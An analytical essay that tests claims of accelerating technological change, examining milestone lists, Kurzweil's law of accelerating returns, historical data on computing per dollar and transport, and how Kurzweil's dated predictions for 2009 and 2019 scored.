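Hawkins predicted a mindstep for 2021, but there is no agreement that one occurred. If ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was the mindstep, he missed by less than two years over a gap of 96 years, which would be impressive. But Hawkins had not said what the mindstep would be, so a supporter could equally have chosen the new Covid-19 vaccines.

Modis's exponential fit predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reports that none appeared. He made that judgment himself, and a more lenient judge might have counted the smartphone or gene editing. The fit also predicted infinitely many milestones by about 2020, which is harder to defend.

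The S-curve forecast was closer than the exponential one, although it was too late. Modis first expected the next milestone in about 2038, and the update moved this to about 2033, 38 years after his 1995 date for the internet. If AI in 2023 was that milestone, the gap was 28 years, compared with 38 on the S-curve and 13 on the exponential.

The most precise date forecast, 13 November 2026, has passed. It came from a 1960 paper by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted a hyperbola to the growth of world population and found that it reached infinity on that day. Korotayev found that the milestone series follow almost the same equation. The population equation had fitted centuries of growth remarkably well, but it implied about 27 billion people in 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. The forecast failed because families began to have fewer children, and growth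 fell from its 1960s peak of around 2 percent a year.

Korotayev's own end dates are in the near future. If the hyperbola for Panov's series held until its end date, turning points comparable to writing or the steam engine would now be arriving about once a year, and soon once a month. AI has advanced very quickly in 2026, but only a very generous count would find that many turning points of this size.

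### The chronicler's logarithm

The main objection to all these lists is that the people who write them may create the acceleration, for example by picking one great event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on.

| Age of event (years) | Gap to the next event (years) | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
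| 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% |

These points fall exactly on a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, even though the table uses no information about the true pace of change. A chronicler could produce the same pattern unintentionally. If important inventions occur at a steady rate, but the chance that anyone remembers one is inversely proportional to its age, the list will contain, on average, as many events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. The gaps between listed events will then shrink toward the present in the same way.

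If this is what happens, the end date should always fall close to the chronicler's own time, because the chronicler measures ages back from there. An early example that fits is from 1909, when the historian Henry Adams divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. A mechanical phase of 300 years ended in 1900, an electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about four, so human thought would reach its limit in 1921. Adams also calculated a version ending in about 2025, so his method could give very different answers.

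Modis's data show the effect. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which each second stands for about 475 years. The last eleven entries, as Modis dated them, are all 400 to 500 years apart, and Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be listing whatever happened in each second. Because of this format, Sagan's list, the only outside list that reaches the 20th century, shows no acceleration over the past 5,000 years. Modis then sorted all 302 dates into time buckets that grow logarithmically with age, chosen so that each held one cluster of dates. This built roughly logarithmic spacing into the 28 milestones.

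A cosmologist could show milestones slowing down instead of speeding up by using a logarithmic scale of time since the Big Bang, rather than time before the present. Much of the early history of the universe happened in its first second, its first few minutes and its first 400,000 years, so the gaps between milestones lengthen with time. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds this slowing pattern in the first few billion years after the Big Bang. Most milestone lists have only one or two entries for that period.

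The choice of milestones can also produce a false slowdown at the end of a list. It often takes decades to learn which inventions matter, so a careful chronicler leaves out most of those from the past ten or twenty years. The latest gap then looks too long, and an S-curve fits better than it should. Modis's finding that no milestone had appeared since the internet may partly reflect this delay.

The objection does not show that the long-run acceleration is an illusion. Stone hand axes changed little over hundreds of thousands of years, while technology changed far more in the 20th century alone, and biased memory cannot explain a difference that large. But historians know this from archaeology and written records rather than from lists of milestones. The lists add a rate of acceleration and an end date, the two results that depend most on the chronicler's choices.

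### Kurzweil's fifteen lists

Kurzweil answers the charge that he picked events to suit his theory by saying that he pooled 15 independent lists made by others, all showing the same trend. Modis's account weakens this reply because it implies that the lists were not independent. According to Modis, all the data came from two of his own articles. One list was his, and Boyer supplied another without dates, which Modis added. Modis says the other twelve lists heavily influenced these two. The fifteenth, which Kurzweil counted as a new source, was an average of thirteen of the others.

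Even 15 truly independent lists would not resolve the objection about logarithms. Averaging helps cancel errors that differ between authors, such as their dates for the taming of fire, which range from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago. It cannot remove a habit that all the authors share, and everyone who writes a history of the universe for human readers gives more space to recent times.

Pooling helps least with estimating the end date. Moving the date from which ages are counted by 30 years changes the age of the printing press by about 6 percent and the age of agriculture by 0.3 percent. Events before the 20th century therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the end comes in 2020 or 2050. The estimate depends on the few later events, and Modis chose most of those in these data.

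### A list with a fixed rule

Someone compiling a list of milestones has much less freedom if a rule decides what goes on it. Mathematics suits this approach because mathematicians publish their open problems and usually agree on when somebody has solved one. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, ranks problems by how often papers mention them and counts how many of the top 100 problems were resolved in each period, whether by people or AI systems.

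The count for the six months to early December 2026 was 32 milestones, during a wave of AI results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The previous record for a whole year was four, and the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 produced fewer than 32 in total, or less than one a year. The 2026 count is equivalent to 64 a year, which is 16 times the old record and around 70 times the old average.

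The worst fault of the milestone lists is that their results follow automatically from how far back each event lies. This count avoids that fault by comparing the number of events in spans of similar length. It could also have shown the opposite result, since the rule allowed years with no solutions.

A ranking by mentions can still favour recently solved problems. A problem that stayed open until 2026 had 30 more years to collect mentions than an equally interesting one solved in 1996, so the top 100 may leave out some past successes. But this bias could explain a 70-fold jump only if the ranking had missed dozens of equally famous solutions every year, which is not believable.

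Milestone counts can also mislead when they use the date a result was recorded instead of the date it was achieved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but that mathematicians had solved some of these years before. Counting status changes would therefore overstate the number of problems solved in that period. Koucký and Rozhoň's *TCS500 benchmark*, a list of problems in theoretical computer science, avoids this by recording the earliest public date found for each solution. But it includes only problems that were open on 1 January 2026, so it provides no data on earlier years for comparison.

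Deciding what counts as a solution also takes judgement. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems using AI models' pairwise comparisons of their importance. Its October edition marks 243 of the 500 as open with some special cases solved, so the number of solved problems depends heavily on whether partial results are included. Mentions in papers are a cruder guide to importance than expert judgement, but they do not depend on AI models' assessments.

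The count also reflects how many problems people give to AI. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had posed to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of a typical result at very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. At that price a company can raise the number of solutions by posing more problems, much as firms can raise patent counts by filing more applications. A fixed top 100 limits this effect because nobody can add easy problems to it.

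Counterexamples, which can take less insight than a general proof, are a minority of AI results and do not explain the jump. They made up 21 percent of the results in the OpenAI release. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

A fixed list eventually runs out. At the recent rate, the other 68 problems would last about a year. If AI instead solved 32 percent of the remaining problems every six months, the number solved in each period would fall from 32 to 22 and then 15, so progress would appear to slow even though the percentage stayed the same. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) sees a similar shortage in mathematics as a whole. People can invent any number of open problems, but few are instructive, and AI is using those up faster than mathematicians replace them.

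### Beyond mathematics

The jump in solved problems is weak direct evidence about the pace of technology. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). One is a method for computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in fewer steps than the standard method when the input is large enough. Aaronson does not expect engineers to adopt it any time soon because the saving is so slight. Another, which came some weeks before the full Riemann hypothesis was resolved, narrowed down where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. Leech and colleagues rate its practical value as none. It removes chance from some methods of testing whether a number is prime, but the versions that use chance are already fast.

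Mathematics is also unusually easy to speed up. A proof needs no laboratory, patients or factory, and a computer can check it if it is written in a formal language. A 70-fold rise in solved problems is therefore better evidence of what AI can do where thinking is the main constraint than of how much faster research is going in general.

Aaronson expects practical benefits eventually, once people understand the new ideas well enough to build on them, unless they leave that work to AI too. If new mathematics spreads as slowly as the electric motor did in factories, even a large effect on technology would not show up in 2026 productivity figures.

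## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the data on computing

Kurzweil's stronger evidence for acceleration comes from computers. A computer has a date, a price and a measurable speed, so compiling data on computers leaves far less room for judgment than compiling a list of turning points. He collected these figures for machines going back to the equipment that tabulated the 1890 US census.

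### What the law claims

Kurzweil first stated the law in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*: as order increases exponentially, the time between important events gets exponentially shorter. By order he meant information that fits a purpose, which in evolution is survival. In his 2001 essay, he attributed the speed-up to feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so better computers bring the next improvement sooner.

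The essay combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

- Exponential growth: the power of a technology, such as computing speed per dollar, grows by a steady percentage.
- A rising growth rate: success attracts more money, so the percentage itself grows exponentially.
- Succession: any one method follows an S-curve, and when it nears its limit another method takes over and keeps the overall growth going.

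Kurzweil notes that computers took ninety years to reach a million instructions per second per $1,000, and that by 2001 they were gaining that much every day. This is evidence of exponential growth, but it doesn't show that the growth rate was rising, because anything that doubles every year will eventually gain more in a day than it did in its first ninety years.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns could survive the end of Moore's law because it covers a succession of computing methods. Kurzweil counts five: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. He expected it to run out and three-dimensional circuits to follow, so a slowdown in ordinary chips would count against him only if nothing replaced them.

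### The equations

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, derives the law from two quantities. V is computing speed per dollar, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, so the solution is an exponential:

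W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

If c₁c₂ is 0.35 a year, knowledge and speed both double every two years, and they go on doubling every two years forever. To get a rising growth rate, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumes that these grow exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution is now a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is itself an exponential:

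W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t))

At any moment the growth rate is c₁c₂N, so it is proportional to spending. If spending doubles every ten years and the growth rate starts at 35 percent, it reaches 70 percent after ten years and 140 percent after twenty. (The 2001 essay starts from the same assumptions but prints a different solution, equivalent to exp(*a*t²), in which the growth rate rises along a straight line.)

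Feedback between computers and knowledge gives only steady exponential growth. The acceleration comes from the assumption about spending (N), which the model does not explain.

The model also leaves out diminishing returns. This amounts to setting β to zero in the growth economists' equation for the production of ideas, so a given effort yields the same percentage gain however advanced the technology is. With any β above zero, exponentially growing effort leads in the long run to a constant growth rate instead of double-exponential growth. In Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips, the growth rate held steady while research effort rose 18-fold. If research effort stands in for N, Kurzweil's equation implies that the growth rate should also have risen 18-fold.

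Kurzweil calls it conservative to assume that speed is only proportional to knowledge, since good ideas often multiply each other's effects. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec instead assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W, where V is speed and W is knowledge. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. But if computers do the research, dW/dt = e^W, and speed follows 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at date T.

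Kurzweil was aware that small changes to the equations can have this effect. With the constants removed, the main possibilities are:

| Growth of knowledge, dW/dt | Solution | Growth rate when W is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| W | Exponential | 1 |
| W ln W | Double exponential | 6.9 |
| W² | Infinite at a finite date | 1,000 |

Kurzweil rejects the last row because finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge, and because the data seemed to match a double exponential. He argues for a logarithmic term by analogy with networks, whose value he takes to grow as *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of users. The analogy does not show that knowledge about computers behaves like a network, so the case for a double exponential must rest on the data.

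### Two histories of computing per dollar

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers by their speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, on a logarithmic scale, and the points curved upwards instead of following a straight line. By his reading, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The formula he fitted to the 20th-century data, where S is calculations per second for $1,000, is

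log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This gives about one calculation per second in 1950 and 2.5 billion in 2000. The implied growth rate is 18 percent a year in 1900, 37 percent in 1950 and 78 percent in 2000. For the years after 2000, Kurzweil also switched to counting the simpler calculations of a neural network, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper. He estimated that this change alone brought his forecasts forward by about six years.

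Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* presents a longer series, from 1850 to 2006. His unit is a person with pencil and paper who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Over those 156 years, the computation a dollar buys grew by a factor of about seven trillion. The table converts his logarithmic rates to ordinary yearly percentages and compares them with Kurzweil's formula at the middle of each period (for the first row, the middle of 1900–1945).

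| Period | Nordhaus: growth in computation per dollar (% a year) | Doubling time (years) | Kurzweil's formula (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | 116 | 25 |
| 1945–1955 | 57 | 1.5 | 37 |
| 1955–1965 | 53 | 1.6 | 42 |
| 1965–1975 | 44 | 1.9 | 49 |
| 1975–1985 | 24 | 3.2 | 57 |
| 1985–1995 | 110 | 0.9 | 66 |
| 1995–2006 | 84 | 1.1 | 78 |

Kurzweil's formula rises smoothly, whereas Nordhaus's rates jump in the 1940s, fall gradually for forty years, jump again in the 1980s and then ease off. His statistical test puts the first break at 1944, though it doesn't clearly distinguish that year from the years around it.

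The two histories differ most on the early 20th century, partly because Kurzweil's first period runs to 1950 and so includes the first electronic computers. Nordhaus warns that the data before 1945 are poor, with estimates for some machines differing by a factor of three. But growth of 25 percent a year from 1900 to 1945 would have multiplied computing per dollar by more than 20,000, and a threefold error is too small to hide such a gain. At a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five events. The abacus user finished the addition tasks in 75 seconds on average, while the calculator operator took 120.

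Nordhaus joined several speed tests end to end, so small errors at each join could add up to a large one. To check, he had a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By that direct test, the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion he got from his chained index.

### Six series and the curves that fit them

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute directly tested whether information technology improves exponentially in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They used Koh and Magee's data on storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each measured both as raw performance and per dollar. Five of the resulting six series reach back to the 19th century. The researchers kept only the record-breaking devices, so each point is the best performance up to its date, and they allowed for correlated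 errors in nearby years.

They fitted a family of curves that contains the exponential as a special case:

y = (1 + *s*(*a* + *b*t))^(1/*s*)

As the shape parameter *s* approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential. When *s* is negative, growth is superexponential, the doubling time falls linearly, and performance becomes infinite on the date the doubling time reaches zero. In all six series *s* was negative by a statistically significant amount, so the exponential was rejected for each.

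After rejecting the exponential, the researchers compared the hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with a pair of exponentials that had different growth rates and were joined at a date estimated from the data. They scored each curve on how closely it fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. But the scores were so close that the researchers declined to rank the three curves.

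Suppose a technology's doubling time was four years in 1950 and two years in 2000.

| Curve | Doubling time in 2025 | Doubling time in 2050 | Total gain, 2000–2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exponentials, with a break before 2000 | 2 years | 2 years | 1 million-fold |
| Double exponential | 1.4 years | 1 year | 110 million-fold |
| Hyperbola | 1 year | 0 (performance is infinite) | Over 1 trillion-fold |

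All three curves agree with what anyone could have observed in 1950 and 2000. As with the milestone hyperbolas, the infinity in 2050 comes from the choice of curve. Nagy and colleagues could estimate singularity dates for their own series, but the uncertainties were too large for the dates to be meaningful. They add that infinite performance is physically impossible, so a hyperbolic trend has to break down before its singularity date, as von Foerster's did.

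A series that is nearly flat until 1944 and grows steadily afterwards, as Nordhaus's roughly does, will fail a test for a single exponential, and a smooth superexponential curve will fit it better. Rejecting the exponential therefore shows that information technology improved faster in the late 20th century than in the 19th, but not that growth was still speeding up at the end. The digital series that Woo and Magee used all start after 1945, and straight lines fit them well.

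Nagy and colleagues say that fits to past data are unreliable guides to the future. For example, the hybrid formula in their later hindcasts fitted the data well but predicted badly.

### Tuomi, Kurzweil and the word "exponential"

In 2002 the researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that the usual versions of Moore's law did not match the history of chips. People quoted doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months as if they were one law, and the real pace had varied from one period to another. Over ten years, doubling every 12 months gives a gain of about 1,000-fold, compared with 32-fold for doubling every 24 months.

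Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003 by comparing two computers. At MIT in 1967 he had used a machine that cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second. He had recently paid $2,000 for one that ran a billion. Kurzweil wrote that neither machine could have existed if Tuomi were right, and he accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear.

If the first machine cost $4 million, the gain per dollar was about eight million-fold, or one doubling every 19 months on average. Tuomi had not denied such a large gain. Comparing two machines gives an average rate but doesn't show whether progress between them was steady, accelerating or full of stops and starts. Kurzweil's own theory requires that it was not a constant exponential.

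The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, came to a similar view of the quarrel in 2014. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* concludes that Tuomi used "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil very loosely. It also checks Kurzweil's statement that "every aspect" of information technology grows exponentially, and finds that the measures had come apart:

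- Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially.
- Processor clock speed stopped doing so in 2004. A chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book had extended the old trend to 2016 using an industry roadmap.
- Main memory (DRAM) chips quadrupled in capacity every three years for two decades, or 59 percent a year. From 1998 they doubled every two years (41 percent), and between 2006 and 2010 they doubled only once (19 percent).
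- The cost of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly after 1990.
- Hard drives got exponentially cheaper for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand hit the factories in October 2011. Prices rose and were then fairly flat.

Kurzweil knew that growth in clock speed had slowed, and he usually stresses price-performance instead. This is sensible because few buyers care how a processor gets its work done. But memory and disk space per dollar also measure price-performance, and their growth slowed too.

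### Computing per dollar since 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and had to account for a change in how chips improve. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so each generation could run faster without overheating. When that stopped, manufacturers put several processor cores on a chip instead, which speeds up only work that can be split among them. Graphics processors (GPUs) split work across many more cores, and most AI now runs on them or on similar chips.

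The table gives Coyle and Hampton's rates as ordinary percentages. They print the rates as base-10 logarithms, so their 19.5 "percent" means growth of 57 percent a year. Their GPU figures use data that Epoch AI compiled for *Trends in GPU price-performance*.

| Hardware | Period | Growth in computation per dollar (% a year) | Doubling time (years) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors | 2000–2005 | 57 | 1.5 | Coyle and Hampton |
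| Ordinary processors | 2005–2015 | 23 | 3.4 | Coyle and Hampton |
| Ordinary processors | 2015–2022 | 3 | 21 | Coyle and Hampton |
| GPUs | 2006–2015 | 39 | 2.1 | Coyle and Hampton |
| GPUs | 2015–2022 | 21 | 3.7 | Coyle and Hampton |

The 3 percent for recent processors is an average of four tests whose results moved in different directions. Growth was still 10 percent a year or more on the two tests of a chip's total work, but the cost of computation rose on one test of a single task. A combined figure for all chips depends on the weight given to GPUs. Growth after 2015 was about 4 percent a year if the GPU share reaches 5 percent by 2022, and about 21 percent if it reaches 50 percent.

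Chips for AI have improved faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 models released between 2007 and 2025. Calculations per dollar grew by 41 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic, which most AI can use, and by 31 percent in 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise. Correcting for inflation would add about three percentage points to these figures.

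Raw speed grew faster, by 62 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's launch prices rose by 15 percent a year. Studies that measure only speed therefore overstate what buyers gained per dollar. Comparing old chips on 16-bit arithmetic with new ones on 4-bit arithmetic overstates the gain further, and Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute some of the most impressive claims about GPUs to such comparisons. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 8 percent a year, which matters because a processor can't use its full speed while it is waiting for data.

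Epoch AI measures the performance per dollar of the chips that customers bought, weighted by spending and corrected for inflation. This grew by 49 percent a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which is also about 49 percent a year over nine years. In November 2026 Epoch AI (2026) still gave 49 percent as the trend since 2023.

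The growth rate has fallen. Nordhaus found 110 percent a year for 1985–1995 and 84 percent for 1995–2006, and the fastest-improving large class of chips now improves by 40 to 50 percent a year. Kurzweil's formula implies 118 percent for 2025. Growth of 118 percent a year compounds to a roughly 2,400-fold gain over ten years, compared with 54-fold at 49 percent. The measures differ, since Nordhaus tested whole computers and Epoch AI uses peak speeds from specification sheets, but using peak speeds would tend to inflate the recent figures.

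A lack of spending cannot explain the shortfall. Customers' spending on the AI chips in Epoch AI's data rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Resources for computing have therefore grown exponentially, as Kurzweil assumed. The growth rate of performance per dollar should have risen with them, but there is no sign that it did, apart from the jump between two generations of chips.

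Computing per dollar has kept growing exponentially, but more slowly. Kurzweil's claim that new kinds of hardware take over when old ones stall also has a reasonable case, because GPUs sustained the growth when ordinary processors stalled. However, GPUs are still integrated circuits, not the new kind of hardware he had in mind. His claim that the growth rate itself rises, which distinguishes his law from Moore's, has failed.

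Kurzweil's chart shows calculations per dollar, which doesn't include gains from better algorithms. Those gains are real. The computing power needed for an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and a defender of Kurzweil's law could argue from this that software now matters more than chips. But adding the gains only to the recent end of the chart would create an acceleration by changing the measure.

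### Transport

The standard counterexample outside computing is speed of travel. A German electric railcar reached 210 kilometres an hour in 1903, and the crew of Apollo 10 came back from the Moon at almost 40,000 kilometres an hour in 1969. That is growth of 8 percent a year across several methods of propulsion, and it would have looked like a good case of succession. Nobody has gone much faster since. If the growth had continued at the same rate, people would now be travelling at 3.7 million kilometres an hour and would reach the speed of light before 2100.

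Ordinary passengers have had the same experience. The first successful jet airliners, in the late 1950s, crossed the Atlantic in about the same time as today's airliners. From 1976, Concorde halved that time, but it burned a lot of fuel and its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land. Its operators retired it in 2003 without a successor, while slower airliners stayed in service.

Physics explains part of this, because doubling a vehicle's speed quadruples its kinetic energy and steeply increases air resistance. Speed is only one measure of transport. Flying has become far cheaper and safer since the 1950s, so a measure such as passenger-kilometres per dollar would show more progress, though far less than in computing.

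Kurzweil's 2001 essay said that the law "applies to all of technology", and transport is clear evidence against that version. His later books limit the precise exponential trends to information technologies, so he can also reply that aircraft are not information technology. Concorde is therefore not a counterexample to the narrower version, but memory chips and hard drives are, because they are clearly information technologies and their progress slowed too.

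## Kurzweil's dated predictions and how they scored

Kurzweil also made dated predictions about what his curves would mean for ordinary life. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, including details such as computers in people's earrings. Researchers can refit a curve when new data arrive, but they can't revise a prediction already in print, though they may still disagree about what it meant.

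A prediction about a product depends on several things. For people to be using translating telephones in 2009, processors had to be fast enough, programmers had to write software that could translate speech, and customers had to want it. If each of these had an independent 80 percent chance, the prediction would have only a 51 percent chance of coming true. A miss is therefore weak evidence about the growth of computing.

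### Kurzweil's own grades

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108. By his count, 89 were entirely correct, 13 were "essentially correct" (they would come true within a few years), 3 were partially correct, 2 were about ten years off and 1 was wrong. The journalist John Rennie reported this tally in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

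By October the list had grown to 147 predictions. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded 115 of them correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counts the first two groups as successes, which gives the 86 percent success rate he quotes. He argues that he made the predictions by decade, so being a year or two late shouldn't count against them.

Some of Kurzweil's grades are generous even on his own evidence. He had predicted that people would create most text by dictation. In his review, he concedes that they did not, but he points to a popular dictation app from December 2009 and grades the prediction partially correct.

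High marks may be normal when futurists grade themselves. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines rated 66 percent of his own team's forecasts from the 1990s as correct and 22 percent as essentially correct, a total of 88 percent.

### What outsiders found

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI forecasts at Oxford, had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He split the text into 172 statements and gave them to each volunteer in a different random order. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false.

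The companion post on methods, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, gives the grading instructions. Kurzweil got a two-year grace period, to 2011. Volunteers had to read vague words such as "routinely" as someone in 1999 would have, give no benefit of the doubt, and not mark a prediction down for being obvious. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to grade and was harsher. It had not been told to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, which may have lowered some marks.

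Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 assessors, 24 of whom graded the whole list.

| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% (12% partially correct) |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

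The volunteers came largely from internet forums and may not have known every product on the market, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp of *Forbes* also found most of the 2009 predictions wrong.

### Four disputed predictions

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 supercomputers would match the human brain, which he put at 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations per second). IBM's Roadrunner, a leading machine of the time, reached a little over one petaflop. Kurzweil graded the prediction essentially correct because IBM was building a 20-petaflop machine that would start running in 2012, while a critic called it laughably wrong. Both had a case, because supercomputers fell nearly twentyfold short but improved fast enough to close the gap in about three years. The prediction fails under Armstrong's two-year grace period but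 would pass under a three-year one.

Kurzweil predicted that translating telephones would be "commonly used" for many pairs of languages. The first popular apps appeared in late 2009, and he graded this prediction essentially correct too, noting that he had not written "ubiquitous". IEEE Spectrum objected to such lawyerly readings. A longer grace period helps in scoring this prediction only if the grader also decides how many users make a technology common.

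Kurzweil predicted that cars would steer themselves on intelligent highways, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. He judged his highway prediction wrong by about ten years. In Armstrong's list, the highways and the local roads were separate statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. The same passage can score zero out of one or one out of two, depending on whether it is counted as one prediction or two. Splitting a passage can also lower a forecaster's score, because one failed assumption may make several statements false.

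The last case is Kurzweil's prediction of a decade of "continuous economic expansion" up to 2009, "despite occasional corrections". He graded it correct, although the decade ended in the worst recession since the 1930s. By his figures, US output fell by 2.4 percent in 2009 but rose by about 20 percent over the ten years, or 1.9 percent a year, which is slow by American standards. Even if the grade is fair, the prediction was loose enough to come true without any acceleration.

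### Late or wrong

Many of the misses look like errors of timing. For example, Kurzweil called three-dimensional chips common in 2009 while citing a forecast that one important type would reach only 6 percent of the chip market by 2015. Stacked memory later became standard in AI hardware, so he was right about the direction.

Other misses were errors of direction rather than timing. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. The software engineer Dan Luu checked the numbers in his essay *futurist predictions* (Luu, 2022) and found that the American gain was about 0.2 years per year, with the long-run trend flat or slowing. By 2016, 15 years after the original prediction, Kurzweil had moved the date back 18 years, to 2029. The miss looks like a delay, but he had predicted acceleration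 where there was none.

Predictions about use in daily life also fail for reasons unrelated to computing power. The assessors for 2019 were unanimous on only five statements. They marked all five false, and all five concerned lifelike contact at a distance, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. Kurzweil had also expected most teaching and most meetings to take place remotely by 2019. Although the technology had been ready for years, both predictions were false that year and came true in many places a few months later because of the pandemic.

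Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were more accurate about computing power than about its uses. He forecast that a $1,000 computer would do a trillion calculations per second, and a home computer with a good graphics card reached roughly that speed, at least at its peak.

By 2019 the pattern had reversed. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that speech recognition and machine translation had recently become good enough to fulfil several predictions, while the forecast switch from silicon to carbon nanotubes showed no sign of happening. Computing per dollar had also fallen far short of the forecast. Kurzweil expected a machine costing about $6,000 in 2019 money to do 20 million billion calculations per second. The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compared this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion, about 1,800 times fewer. Choosing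 an expensive Apple computer exaggerates the gap, since $6,000 worth of graphics cards would have come within a factor of roughly 40.

The length of the delay matters more than the miss itself. A forecaster who gets the growth rate right but the starting point wrong will be late by the same number of years every time. Kurzweil's supercomputer was three years late on a forecast made about ten years ahead. The other machine was forecast 20 years ahead, and even a 40-fold shortfall would take about nine years to close at the 49 percent annual growth that Epoch AI measures for AI chips. The two machines are not strictly comparable, but a delay that grows with the forecast horizon suggests that the assumed growth rate was too high.

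Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 list again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was ten years early, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he thought. The 2039 test seems more promising. The score will probably rise either way, because most of the predictions will stay true once they come true.

### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's best-known date is 2029, when he expects a computer to pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether this would happen. Under the rules, three judges hold two-hour typed conversations with the computer and with each of three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high as most of the people for humanness.

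The length of the conversation makes a large difference. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave judges five minutes with a person and a chatbot. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to imitate a human, the judges took it for the person 73 percent of the time. That result would not win the bet, but it makes a win by 2029 look quite likely.

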